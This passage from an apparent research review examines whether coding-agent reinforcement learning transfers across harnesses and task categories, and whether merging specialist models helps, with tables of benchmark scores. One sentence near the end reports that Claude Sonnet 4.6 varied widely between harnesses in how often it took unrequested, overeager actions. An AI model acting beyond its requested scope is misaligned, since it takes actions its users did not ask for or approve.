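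For a separate experiment on harnesses, the team trained the 9B model on coding tasks in four simple harnesses. It then tested the model in those four and in three others: Codex, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent. Averaging the published scores for each set gives these results:

| Benchmark | Training harnesses: before | Training harnesses: after | Other harnesses: before | Other harnesses: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
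| SWE-bench Verified | 62.6 | 66.7 | 61.8 | 64.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 45.6 | 47.8 | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| MiMo Code Bench (mini) | 54.4 | 61.8 | 51.3 | 55.2 |

The model improved in every harness on every benchmark. The average gain in the unfamiliar harnesses was about half to nine-tenths of the gain in the training harnesses. In a similar experiment on DeepSWE, the average score in the same three unfamiliar harnesses rose from about 50% to 66%.

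It is less clear that training in several harnesses caused this. The natural comparison is with a model trained in only one harness, but the team didn't publish that model's scores in the others. Much of the 9B model's flexibility came from imitation. On SWE-bench Verified, the gap between its scores in its best and worst harnesses fell from 24 points to 7 after imitation and was still 7 after reinforcement learning. Neither 9B experiment compared graded and binary rewards, so neither supports a conclusion about grading.

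### Interference between kinds of software task

Average scores can also hide losses on some kinds of task. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *One to More, More to One*, looked for such losses while training Qwen3.6-27B on 6,723 repository tasks with only binary rewards. They evaluated the model on 618 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, sorted into group A (services, data and security), group B (user-facing applications) and group C (systems and tools).

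The paper describes a "category see-saw", in which one category improves while another gets worse. Across 50 checkpoints, the average gain over the starting model was 1.13 points overall but only 0.08 points in the weakest category. Training on equal numbers of tasks from each category raised these gains only slightly, to 1.37 points overall and 0.19 in the weakest category.

Some of this pattern is probably noise. The spread in the published results suggests that repeated evaluations of one model in one category vary by about 1.4 points. The see-saw analysis averages two evaluations, which reduces the variation to about 1 point. Even if all three categories had truly improved by the same amount, noise of this size would leave the weakest about 0.8 points below the average. The observed gap was 1.05 points, so these averages are weak evidence for the see-saw, though it may be real.

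### Training specialists and merging them

Zhao and colleagues then trained one specialist per category. After an initial round of reinforcement learning, they trained each specialist on its own successful rollouts, giving extra weight to tasks it was still likely to fail. They then ran a second round of reinforcement learning on a new selection of tasks, followed by more training on successful rollouts.

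To merge the specialists, the team had a new copy of the original model attempt tasks from all three categories. The specialist for each category served as a teacher. If the teacher was more likely than the student to write a given token, training made that token more probable, and if it was less likely, training generally made it less probable. These are the shares of tasks solved:

| Model | A | B | C | All 618 tasks |
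|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.7% | 54.4% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| One model trained on all tasks | 54.8% | 56.7% | 55.1% | 55.5% |
| One model trained on equal numbers per category | 54.4% | 57.1% | 54.6% | 55.3% |
| Specialists after the first round | 53.5% | 55.1% | 52.6% | – |
| Specialists after all stages | 59.6% | 58.9% | 57.5% | – |
| Merged model | 58.1% | 59.4% | 56.6% | 58.0% |

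After the first round, every specialist was worse in its own category than the model trained on everything. This is evidence against simple interference between categories, because the general model apparently benefited from tasks outside each one. However, the general model also trained on far more tasks than the specialists did. The specialist for user-facing applications had only 516.

The specialists overtook the general model only after further stages of training, and the largest overall gain came when they first trained on their own successful rollouts. No general model received the same extra training and new selection of tasks, so the merged model's advantage could come from the additional training rather than the division into categories.

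The merged model kept its lead under other conditions. On a revised version of SWE-bench Pro, with new instructions and tests and a different harness, it solved 86.2% of tasks, while the starting model and the model trained on all tasks each solved 81.6%. The model trained on all tasks had therefore lost the gain it showed on the 618 original tasks. The team had used those 618 tasks to choose that model's best checkpoint, which may have inflated the original gain. On SWE-bench Multilingual, in a third harness, the merged model solved 71.8%, the model trained on all tasks 69.4% and the starting model 67.9%. Limits on output length differed between some of these evaluations, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

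A reward for patch quality could create similar conflicts, for example if a penalty on patch size suited bug fixes but not new features. These results don't show whether it would, because the specialists' reward was also binary.

### Correctness, efficiency and scope

These three studies provide the most evidence on correctness, which improved across many benchmarks and several harnesses. The evidence on efficiency is narrower and mixed. Surge AI's model needed fewer steps on two benchmarks, but token use generally rose along with scores in Xiaomi's full-scale runs on coding, office work and visual design.

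The studies contain much less evidence on whether improvements in patch quality or attention to scope also transfer. In the smaller experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a preference for small edits carried over to new types of fault and to bugs in Java, but the experiment covered only local repairs. Unrequested actions may be especially sensitive to the harness, because Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of overeager runs varied widely between harnesses.

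Xiaomi trained one model with groupwise grading and another with a binary reward to compare the two methods, and these models would suit a test of transfer. Maintainers could compare the models' patches, without knowing which model wrote each one, on unfamiliar kinds of task and in harnesses that neither model has used.
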